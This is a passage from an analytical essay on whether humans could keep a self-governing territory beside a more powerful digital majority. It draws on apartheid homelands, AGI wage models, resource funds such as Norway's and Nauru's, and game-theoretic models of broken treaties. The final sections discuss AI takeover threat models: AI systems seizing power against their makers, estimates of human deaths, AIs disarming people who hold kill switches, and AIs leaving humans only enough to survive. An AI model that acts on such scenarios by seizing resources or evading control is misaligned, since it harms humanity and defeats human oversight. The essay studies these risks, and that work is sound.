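The government then offered the homelands independence. Transkei accepted in 1976, followed by Bophuthatswana, Venda and Ciskei. About eight million people lost their South African citizenship as a result. Connie Mulder, the minister in charge, told Parliament in 1978 that if the policy ran its full course, "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship". No other country recognised the new states.

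White-owned farms, mines and factories still needed black workers. Pass laws let them in while they had jobs and permits. Other black people could generally stay in a town for no more than 72 hours, and police arrested millions of people for breaking these laws. The government also forced about 3.5 million people to move between 1960 and 1983, many of them to the homelands.

The land in South Africa's homelands could not support their people. A government commission concluded in the 1950s that farming in the reserves could support only about half of the people already there, even after heavy investment, and the government spent much less than the commission advised. Most homelands were also divided into separate pieces. Bophuthatswana's were scattered over hundreds of miles, so its government could not control movement between them without South Africa's cooperation.

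The homelands had parliaments and flags, but the South African government paid much of the cost and backed rulers who cooperated. In 1963 opponents of separation won most of the 45 elected seats in Transkei's assembly. But 64 chiefs, whom the government could dismiss, also had seats, and they helped make Kaiser Matanzima, who supported separation, chief minister. When soldiers overthrew Bophuthatswana's president in 1988, South African troops put him back in power the same day.

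Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the KwaZulu homeland, refused independence, so the homeland's people kept their South African citizenship. When South Africa became a democracy in 1994, it absorbed all ten homelands and restored citizenship to everyone who had lost it.

Some white Afrikaners then wanted a territory of their own because they were about to lose control of the state. Their position was closer to that of humans facing a digital majority. The new constitution created a council to study the idea, but Afrikaners were not a majority in any large area, few wanted to move, and the council achieved very little. A group that waits until it has lost power may find no suitable place for a territory.

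### Consent, citizenship and land

Indigenous peoples in Alaska, Nunavut and Greenland campaigned for their settlements and approved them, whereas the South African government designed the homelands for people who mostly did not want them. This difference is important, but a government can fake consent. Transkei's leaders asked for independence, and Ciskei's reported that nearly 99% of voters supported it in 1980. A better test is whether people could refuse without losing what they already had. Alaska Natives could have held out for better terms while the oil companies waited. Black South Africans who rejected the homelands still had no vote in Parliament and still had to carry passes.

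Rights outside the territory are harder to fake. Greenlanders are Danish citizens, elect two members of Denmark's parliament and are free to move to Copenhagen. Inuit in Nunavut and Native Americans have similar rights in Canada and the United States. These groups have self-government in addition to national citizenship, whereas self-government in South Africa's homelands replaced it.

Land quality alone matters less than one might expect. Nunavut depends on outside money at least as heavily as the homelands did, and Bophuthatswana had some of the world's richest platinum deposits. But Nunavut's residents can vote against the governments that fund them, in Ottawa as well as at home, and can leave if the money stops. People in the homelands had no such vote, and the law kept them on the land even where it was too poor to support them.

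If a digital majority gave humans a large and beautiful territory, but the same law ended their rights to vote, own property and live anywhere else, the territory would be a homeland in the apartheid South African sense. Humans could do the same to digital minds by making them citizens of a remote data-centre zone while their work supported everyone else. Moravec's exit rule for people who become machines comes close, though he would let them choose.

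Humans who accept a territory should therefore keep their citizenship of the wider state. The founding law should also stop the territory's leaders from giving that citizenship away, as Transkei's leaders did for many people who had never lived in Transkei.

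## Could a human territory support itself beside a far more productive digital economy?

A human territory could support itself for a long time if it owned land, resources or shares that the digital economy had to pay for, but it could not count on wages. Greenland and Nunavut rely on grants from richer governments that their people help elect. Humans might get no such grant, so they would have to live off work, investments or natural resources, or make what they needed without trade.

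### What an hour of work can earn

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. They can gain when they give up different amounts of one good to make another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 spare parts or 20 meals, while a person can make 1 part or 1 meal. In the time it takes to make a meal, the machine could make 5 parts, but the person could make only 1. If they trade at 3 parts a meal, the person gets 3 parts for an hour's cooking, and the machine's owner saves 2 parts on every meal.

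The person has a job even though the machine cooks 20 times as fast. But nobody will pay more than 5 parts for the meal, because the machine could make it at that price, and 5 parts may not be enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. People keep far fewer horses than they did before the car, largely for entertainment. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

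The example also assumes a fixed number of machines. If anyone can build more, the cost of running another machine limits the human wage. If a machine can do an hour of human work with 0.1 kWh of electricity, then, ignoring hardware costs, a person cannot earn more than the price of 0.1 kWh per hour, or 1 kWh for a ten-hour day. A person eats about 2.3 kWh of food a day. In recent years raw wheat has cost roughly as much per kWh of food energy as wholesale electricity, so a day's wage would buy less than half the wheat a person needs.

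A machine like this would not be especially efficient, since a human body also uses about 0.1 kWh an hour (2.3 kWh a day divided by 24). The machine is cheaper to run because it uses no energy when it isn't working, whereas people need food to sustain them through sleep, childhood and old age. The limit on wages would be higher if the hardware were expensive and lower if the machines improved.

### Two models of wages

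In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar limit for the whole economy. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which need not. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.

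It would be profitable to put machines on all the bottleneck work, although comparative advantage might suggest leaving some of it to humans. If humans did part of it, their output would stay the same while the machines' output kept growing, and the human part would hold back everything else. Once machines do that part too, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power that their work saves. Supplementary workers whom machines never replace earn even less, because otherwise it would be worth replacing them.

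Wages could stay above zero while workers' share of total income fell towards zero. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* is the computing power machines have, workers' share is at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*). When *Q* is ten times *H*, the limit is 9%. When *Q* is a thousand times *H*, it is 0.1%.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a "no-AGI zone", work as before and be better off. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this with an older argument that a superhuman AI might trade with humans as humans might trade with ants, because its time would be valuable.

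The no-AGI zone, a kind of human territory, works only under certain conditions. Restrepo assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and he acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete for others, such as land. At the world's average yield, a hectare of wheat produces about 14,000 kWh of food energy a year, enough for 16 people. Solar panels on the same hectare might generate 900,000 kWh. If a machine used 0.1 kWh an hour to do one person's work, that would power the yearly work of 4,500 people. If land goes to the highest bidder, the 16 people who could live on the wheat would have to outbid the owner of those machines.

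Restrepo answers that humans also own the land, so their wages and rents together would still rise. That helps only the humans who own land, and only while they keep it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full automation might not help workers. The owners of AI systems might also gain so much political power that workers would not receive the full value of what they produce. But Thompson and colleagues think computing power may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes, because chip improvements have slowed, and this would give humans more time to save.

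In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over steadily harder ones. Automation makes workers less scarce, but it also encourages investment in machines, which makes workers scarcer again. Whether workers become more or less scarce overall depends on which happens faster.

| Scenario | Assumption | Result |
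|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Wages and output both rise, output by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some hard ones remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

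In the model, a unit of capital can do as much as one worker on any task that machines can do. If machines can do a fraction *a* of all tasks, workers earn more than machines only while there are more than *a* / (1 − *a*) units of capital per worker. This threshold is 9 units when machines can do 90% of tasks and 99 units when they can do 99%, and no amount of capital is enough when they can do every task.

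Scarce resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for 10% of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, wages are no higher than the return on the machines that could replace workers.

Optimists expect some human work to remain valuable. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. A reply in the discussion of *AI rights for human safety* mentions "cost disease", in which the part of the economy that machines cannot speed up takes a growing share of spending. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total labour income need not fall even as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, if the remaining human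 work becomes valuable enough. If human tasks shrank by 20% a year, each remaining task would have to earn 25% more every year to keep total income level.

All this depends on some tasks remaining that only humans can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks comparative advantage will protect workers in the short term but that in the long run "this will no longer apply". Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, challenges the assumption that automation will keep creating at least as many opportunities as it destroys. It would be unwise to found a territory that could support itself only if such tasks remained.

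### Jobs reserved for humans

The territory could reserve certain jobs for humans by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of them, wages can keep rising even when machines could do every job. By the formula above, if the law reserves 10% of all work for humans, wages start to rise again once capital exceeds 9 units per worker.

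Such a law could give people in a human-only service zone useful work and spread income among them, but it would not bring in money from outside. Moravec described the problem in 1993. A service economy works because some of its customers earn money in farming and manufacturing and spend it on services. If robots do all the farming and manufacturing but buy no services, money flows out of the service economy and does not return.

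Suppose that a territory receives 100 units of rent a year from digital firms and has no other outside income. However much its people work for each other, for example by cutting hair or teaching children, over time they can import only 100 units of goods a year. If the rent stops, the imports will stop too, even if everyone still has a job.

The zone could earn outside income if digital minds wanted things because humans had made them. Thompson and colleagues use sport as an example, since human effort and struggle are part of what makes it worth watching. Restrepo is sceptical of the general idea. He thinks enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child better treatment because it came from a machine. Both may be right, since sports fans want to see a person compete, while patients want to get well.

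Even slight demand for human work among digital minds could earn the territory a great deal. If the digital economy were 10,000 times the size of the human one and spent 0.01% of its income on human performances and crafts, the territory's exports would equal its previous income. Emulations who remember concerts and football might well pay for them. But their successors may not share those memories, and a territory that relied on these exports would be vulnerable to changes in taste.

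### Rich and weak

Humans start out owning nearly everything, so they could live off their property. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), an interview about property rights for AI, Guive Assadi agrees with a picture in which AI systems do basically all the work and humans live on the proceeds of land and companies. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib, objects to calling such people "marginalized". He argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, we would say they were fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge.

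Humans might not stay in charge if they spent some of their income while everyone else reinvested. Suppose a human territory owns 10% of the world's wealth and all wealth earns 50% a year. (Growth is faster in *Plan A*, where, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy roughly doubles every year.) The territory spends 5% of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by 45%, while the digital owners spend nothing and theirs grows by 50%.

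| Year | Territory's wealth, compared with the start | Share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 41 times | 7.3% |
| 25 | 11,000 times | 4.5% |
| 50 | 117 million times | 2.0% |
| 100 | 14 quadrillion times | 0.4% |

After 50 years the territory is over 100 million times richer, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by four-fifths. If it started with Caplan's 90%, it would lose its majority after about 65 years.

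How much this matters depends on what humans want to buy. The territory could afford far more computing power and manufactured goods than it needed. But Earth's land would not have grown 100-million-fold. If everyone bid for land in proportion to their wealth, a 2% share of wealth would buy about 2% of the land. A smaller share of the world's wealth would probably pay for less protection too.

The territory can slow its relative decline by spending a smaller percentage of its wealth as it gets richer. After ten years, 0.5% of its wealth would buy four times as much as 5% did at the start. If it spent only 0.5% a year throughout, it would have to limit its spending in the early years, but it would still have 8.6% of world wealth after 50 years.

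Lower returns would be harder to overcome. If digital investors earned 60% a year and the territory earned 50% and kept to its original spending, its share after 50 years would be about 0.08%. Such a gap in returns could easily arise. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) mentions that some private firms may be open only to large investors. Digital minds might also think faster and know more about the businesses they were buying. A common fund would at least let humans invest as one large buyer.

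Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce the income. Cash payments give people little control, because recipients depend on the government to keep paying. A public fund can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. People who own shares individually don't need the government to act for them. Moravec reports that James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed a version of this in the early 1980s, in which all citizens would own stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

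As the most extreme option, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens a "kill switch" that could shut down or destroy their share of the equipment, much as workers can now withdraw their labour. They offer this mainly as an illustration and recognise the danger. If the equipment ran digital minds, the switch could also kill those minds, which would give them an urgent reason to disarm the citizens who held it.

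Ownership of anything outside the territory depends on someone else's law. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia could do little about it. *On owning galaxies* goes further, arguing that AI will wipe out all existing structures, so shareholders shouldn't expect the present system to continue on a larger scale. Assets inside the territory are less exposed to foreign courts, which is one reason to want land and minerals as well as shares.

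### Income from land and resources

Rent, unlike wages, could keep pace with the digital economy. In Korinek and Suh's model with minerals, mineral owners always receive 10% of world income. A territory that owned 5% of the minerals would receive 0.5% of world income, however large the economy became and however little its human residents produced.

But the model simply assumes that the 10% stays constant. Rent can shrink when buyers find a substitute. Chile depended largely on exports of natural nitrate until chemists in Germany learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Digital minds that could mine asteroids might also lose interest in the territory's ore. The most reliable rent would come from something that digital minds needed and could not easily replace, but they would also have the most reason to take it.

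Moravec's own model for life after work was the Gulf oil states. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used oil money to hire foreign workers, who played the part of his robots, and gave citizens free health care, education and undemanding jobs. He thought most citizens seemed happy to simply live their lives, and that the only threat to stability came from poorer neighbours. (Iraq had invaded Kuwait three years before he wrote.)

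The Gulf states show that a small group can stay rich while others do most of the work. In the Emirates only about one resident in ten is a citizen. But most foreign workers cannot become citizens, and many have to leave if they lose their jobs. A human territory that treated digital workers this way would deny them the rights it demanded for itself. Deportation would also be harder to enforce if the workers were far more capable than the police.

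Oil runs out, so some governments invest the money they make from it. Norway began paying oil money into a fund in 1996. In 2025 the fund passed 20 trillion kroner, or more than 3.5 million kroner (about $350,000) for each Norwegian. It invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it puts at 3% a year after inflation. This protects the fund's buying power, but a fund that only kept its buying power would soon be a tiny part of an economy that grew by 50% a year.

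Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. Its constitution stops the legislature from spending the fund's principal but does not protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2025 the fund was worth over $100,000 per resident, but the dividend was $1,000 because the state now spends most of what it withdraws on public services. Residents may think this is reasonable, but it shows that people can own a fund collectively without having a secure income from it.

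Nauru, a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres, had a similar opportunity and lost almost everything. Foreign companies and governments mined its phosphate, a fertiliser, for six decades before independence in 1968. Nauruans then took over the mines, and in the 1970s they were among the richest people in the world per head. They paid no income tax, and the government put some of the revenue into a trust for when the phosphate ran out.

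Nauru's trust bought hotels and an office tower in Melbourne, and the government ran an airline with far more seats than the island needed. Nauru also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. Bad investments, fraud and borrowing shrank the trust from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to about A$140 million in 2002. By then the best phosphate was gone, and mining had made about four-fifths of the island unusable.

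Nauru then sold what it had left, mainly its location and its independence. Since 2001 Australia has paid it, with some interruptions, to hold asylum seekers. A 2024 treaty gave Nauru A$140 million for its budget and police, and gave Australia a say over its agreements with other countries on security, banking and telecommunications. After independence, Nauru had valuable phosphate, few people and full control of the money. Nobody invaded it or took the phosphate, but its institutions were too weak to stop officials from wasting the money.

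A human territory could also tax digital firms operating there, as Moravec suggested. He expected poorer countries to compete by offering sites and raw materials at lower tax rates. The territory would do better to charge for land and minerals than to tax profits, because firms can avoid a profit tax by moving but can't take the land with them. It would also need an independent body to manage the money, with accounts open to every resident.

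### Living without trade

If all outside income failed, the territory could try to produce everything itself. A reader commenting on Caplan's review at Econlib argued that if the owners of a digital economy refused to trade with other people, those people would be no worse off than before, as if the owners lived in another solar system. In principle, humans could maintain today's living standard, because they already know how to do so without digital minds.

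The comparison with another solar system fails because the digital economy would be on the same planet as the human territory. Farming now uses about a third of the world's land, so feeding 8 billion people with present methods would require a very large reserve. Digital minds comparing wheat with solar panels as uses of that land might consider the reserve extremely wasteful.

A border would not protect the territory's climate either. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If the digital economy doubled that rate every year using nuclear reactors or power beamed from space, after six years its waste heat would warm the Earth about as strongly as the carbon dioxide that humans have added so far. The territory would therefore need a limit on waste heat produced outside its border, but with a closed economy it would have nothing to offer in exchange.

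A small territory of a few hundred thousand people could grow food and build houses, but advanced chips, jet engines and modern drugs depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. It would have to import these or accept a lower standard of living. Sudden isolation would be worse than planned isolation. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in the early 1990s, after it lost Soviet oil and trade.

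Some imports would be cheap. For example, the territory could buy a drug design once and then make the drug itself, though it would need to check the design for hidden flaws. Defence would be much harder to supply at home, because weapons that humans built without digital help would soon be obsolete. The territory could more realistically aim to produce enough food, water and power to survive a blockade for several years, and buy the rest with rent and dividends.

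A self-sufficient territory would also have to persuade its people to stay. Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, left East Germany, until the government built a wall to keep the rest in. West Germany was richer and freer, though East Germany was not especially poor. The gap between a human territory and a digital economy could be far wider. If a child had a cancer that could be cured only outside the territory, most parents would leave.

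The Amish have done better. About 400,000 of them live in North America, using limited technology beside one of the world's richest societies. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years, and most of their children choose to join the church. They have large families, a shared faith and a strong community, none of which a government can easily create. But they are not self-sufficient. They sell furniture and food to their neighbours, use hospitals and rely on the US Army for defence.

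People who leave can also take some of the territory's wealth with them. Under Moravec's exit rule, they get enough money to start again in space, and under the Klamath termination law, much of the forest was sold to pay departing members. A territory could instead let people leave freely and keep receiving dividends, but not cash in their share of the land.

### Should owners be free to sell?

The critique of *Plan A*'s epilogue proposes making people's claims on resources in space inalienable, so that no one could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. It notes that the law already stops people from selling their organs or their future Social Security payments.

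The critique cites Russia as a warning. From 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

Russia is weaker evidence for a ban on sales than it first appears, because vouchers were only part of the privatisation programme. Managers and workers also got large stakes in their own firms on favourable terms. Some of the biggest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995, when the government let well-connected banks cheaply acquire its stakes in oil and metal companies. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those deals. Similarly, a ban on selling individual plots would have prevented only part of the Native American land loss under allotment.

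There is a good case for letting people sell their land. An owner may need money for an operation or want a safer investment than the territory. Trammell and Ho compare the question with whether to give poor people food stamps or cash. With cash, people could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or trust that the next payment would come. A ban on sales can also leave people with an asset that loses its value, as Nauru's phosphate land did, and it keeps land from those who could use it better.

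A mass sale may not happen. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *Plan A* doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy more than a small minority of the claims, since each would be worth roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. This is a fair point about the first few years, but it is less reassuring later, when some buyers could have become 100 million times richer.

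Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for restricting people's choices. People may save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working. Governments can provide some kinds of control more cheaply than individuals can. Concentrated ownership may also harm people who took no part in the sales that produced it. The third reason matters most for a human territory, because each sale can weaken everyone who stays.

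Suppose 1,000 families own equal plots, and a digital buyer offers each family $2 million for a plot the family values at $1 million. Each sale makes the territory harder to govern and defend, which costs every other family $2,000. A family gains $1 million by selling, whatever the others do, but its sale costs the other 999 families about $2 million in total. If they all sell, each family gains $1 million from its own sale and loses about $2 million from the others' sales.

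The territory can prevent this without banning all deals. It could own the land in common, rent it out for limited periods and let people spend their share of the income however they like. When investments earn 50% a year, a ten-year lease at a steady rent is worth 98% as much as an outright sale (1 − 1/1.5¹⁰), because buyers place little value on income more than ten years away. If buyers expected rents to rise quickly, a sale would bring in much more than a lease, but the territory would also lose more by selling. However, a lease is better than a sale only if the tenant leaves when it ends.

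## What would make a stronger digital majority leave humans their land?

A digital majority able to take the human territory would refrain only if it gained more by doing so than the land was worth to it. Economists study this kind of choice as a repeated game. In each round, a player decides whether to cooperate by comparing what it could grab now with what it would lose later.

Suppose respecting the territory brings the majority a benefit *b* every year, perhaps from trade or from avoiding a war. Seizing it would bring a one-time gain *G* and end the yearly benefit for good. The majority cares less about the future than the present, so a benefit next year is worth only δ times as much as the same benefit today. Respecting the territory forever is then worth *b* + δ*b* + δ²*b* and so on, which adds up to *b* / (1 − δ). The majority therefore respects the territory as long as *b* ≥ (1 −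 δ)*G*.

If δ is 0.95, *b* must be at least 5 when *G* is 100 and at least 50 when *G* is 1,000. The promise does not appear in the condition, so it protects humans only if the majority would lose something by breaking it.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu models a ruler who can take everything his citizens produce but may lose power at any time. Such a ruler cares less about the future because someone else may be in power by then. If he has a 10% chance of losing power each year, his effective discount factor δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9).

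| Yearly chance of losing power | Effective δ | *b* needed if *G* = 100 | *b* needed if *G* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 14.5 | 145 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 52.5 | 525 |

The last row may be the most realistic for digital minds if newer editions replace them very often, as Shulman and Bostrom expect. Minds that cared about their successors would be more patient.

Acemoglu also finds that a ruler is more tempted to break an agreement when there is more to take. In his model, taxes that discourage investment can even help, because they hold output low enough that the ruler prefers to keep the agreement. A human territory might be safer if it kept less of its wealth where the majority could easily seize it.

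### When the balance of power is about to shift

Political scientists have used similar reasoning to explain wars. Suppose humans and digital minds disagree over who gets resources that yield 1 unit a year, and so are worth 20 units in total when δ is 0.95. The winner of a war would get everything. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 5% chance from next year on.

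Fighting now is worth 16 units to humans, minus the cost of the war. Under a peaceful deal, the digital side can give them at most the whole unit this year. From next year it will offer only what they could get by fighting, which is at most 0.05 units a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.95 units to humans, so they do better by fighting if the war would cost them less than about 14 units, or 70% of everything at stake.

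This example follows James Fearon's model of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Neither side has to be greedy or misjudge the other for war to start. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the model to states and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

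Humans could easily lose more than that in a war with digital minds, so this is not a recommendation to start one. But it gives the digital side a reason to offer guarantees early. Fearon notes that a rising power may want to limit its own strength to avoid an attack. Digital minds could accept limits on copying or weapons for the same reason, though the limits would help humans only if the digital side could not remove them later.

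Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in 1938. The border region that Germany demanded contained most of the country's fortifications, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months after getting it. Humans should therefore judge a request for a small territory by what the territory contains. Giving up one power station might make everything else much harder to defend.

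In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe a stronger side that makes its promises believable by giving away power. A rich elite facing a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but the citizens know that it will have no reason to keep the promise once the danger has passed. To be believed, it has to give them the vote. The citizens want the vote because their strength may not last, and an institution can preserve some of it.

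Humans are in a similar position now, but the comparison is only partly encouraging. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracies last because people build parties and unions that they would lose in a coup, and because the majority may gain more control over the army. The new institution therefore also changes effective power. But democracy gives power to the larger group, while a human territory would have to protect a group that was losing its majority.

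Humans who retire from power on a pension resemble Acemoglu's rulers more closely. He points out that a ruler might agree to step down in return for yearly payments, which would leave everyone better off. But the citizens cannot commit to keep paying, because an ex-ruler has no power to make them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) made this two-sided problem central to its explanation for awarding Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics prize. The problem helps explain why rulers cling to bad institutions, and it could also lead humans to refuse a good bargain with digital minds.

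### The cost of sparing the Earth

Once the digital economy has spread into space, *G* could be a tiny part of what the majority owns. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise leaves humans 0.01% of all resources, which for the Sun's output alone would be about 220,000 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth. They also suggest a lower minimum of a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which comes to 0.0008% for 8 billion people. Less firmly, they suggest a higher minimum of 10% for humanity as it exists today.

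A stronger digital majority would need a reason to leave humans their land, even if it lost little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that Earth receives the same share of the Sun's light as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could give any particular stranger $77 and never notice, but he doesn't. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would likewise lose little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but it would leave one only if it wanted something that the gap provided.

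Yudkowsky adds that we shouldn't count on superintelligences being too easygoing to want all the sunlight. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel would call the project a failure and build another AI. Even a lazy AI might create hard-working successors to serve it.

The usual answer is that an AI would need only a very slight concern for humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment as well would forfeit more, but probably still under a billionth.

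Yudkowsky could accept all these figures. He says that sustaining human bodies would take only about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The disagreement is about how likely an AI is to want to sustain them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, suggests that training on human writing could be enough to make an AI want to. Most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it with little effort or risk, and an AI might feel the same about us. A commenter replies that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species they did not care enough about.

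Redwood Research estimates an 85% chance that an AI which seized power against its makers' wishes would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. It still expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction, after allowing for cases where a small motive isn't enough. One reader who accepts the basic argument puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. These guesses cover hostile AI takeovers and exclude futures in which emulated people hold much of the power. A digital majority descended partly from humans might care about us much more.

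An AI that cares a little about humans might also share nothing with them beyond what they need to survive. The same reader imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid that. But once humans had enough to stay alive, it would keep every other star, since each is worth 100 times as much to it when it uses the star itself, and humans could be safe without getting their 0.01%.

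To spare Earth, digital minds might also have to give up more than the sunlight that reaches it. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which makes it the best nearby source of material for computers. Digital minds that wanted this material would have to leave the Sun intact or light Earth another way.

Leaving humans their land takes the largest share of the majority's resources while its economy is still confined to Earth. A reserve of 0.01% of the world's land would cover about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of East Timor. With 8 billion people living there, it would be nearly twenty times as crowded as Manhattan. A reserve that gave them a tolerable life would have to be thousands of times larger and would take up land the digital economy could use immediately.

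Delay also means a greater loss at that stage. If the digital economy doubles every year, waiting a month leaves it about 6% smaller at every later date until it reaches some other limit. Redwood Research mentions impatience as one reason a slight concern for humans might not save them. Another is an industrial race, in which any group that held back for the sake of humans would fall behind its rivals.

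Humans would also be losing power during these years. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf one without it, so the digital majority may have less use for the Earth just as it becomes able to take humans' land without a fight. The most dangerous time may be earlier, when digital minds are already stronger than humans but still need the same land.

### Gold in the Black Hills

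Land can also become valuable after someone has promised to leave it alone. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty with the Sioux after a war that forced the army to abandon several forts. The treaty reserved a large area for the Sioux, including the Black Hills in present-day South Dakota, and had the same three-quarters rule that the Kiowa had. The government valued peace, and few settlers wanted the hills then.

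In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. The country was in a depression, and prospectors rushed in. The army removed some of them at first. The government offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year for mining rights, and they refused. In November 1875 President Grant privately decided that the army would stop removing prospectors.

War followed in 1876. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn that June, but in August Congress decided to give the Sioux no more food until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the resulting agreement. Congress took the land anyway in February 1877, and one mine there later produced about 40 million ounces of gold.

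In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million, most of it interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund is now worth well over $1 billion.

In the formula, the gold raised *G*. At the same time, *b* was falling because railways had made it easier to fight in the region and hunters were wiping out the bison that the Sioux lived on. The treaty could therefore fail eight years later even if everyone had been sincere in 1868.

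Humans could not list everything that digital minds might one day want from human territory, but the treaty could set in advance how the two sides would share new finds. Suppose a mineral deposit is worth 1,000 and the treaty gives the digital side 90% of the proceeds. Seizing the land would then gain it only another 100, so *b* would have to be 5 instead of 50. Greenland's agreement to share its mineral income with Denmark works a little like this. The digital side could still demand a better share later, but it could get most of the benefit without breaking the treaty.

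### Trade, guarantors and rivals

Trade adds less to *b* than the value of the goods traded. If digital minds buy goods worth 60 units a year from the territory but could make them elsewhere for 57, they gain only 3 from the trade. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would pay that only if he valued the cookie that much and couldn't buy one for less. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans but could sometimes gain more by taking their land.

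A stronger group may respect property because it wants the weaker one to invest. In *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry 2024), people don't invest if they expect the elite to take their investments, so the elite can gain by extending property rights to more of them. This incentive would protect humans while digital minds wanted what humans might build, but much less once digital minds could build everything faster themselves.

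Humans could also encourage digital minds to cooperate by giving them what they want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this for AI systems with unintended but modest desires, so that they have less reason to work against people. But it warns that this stops being a solution once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

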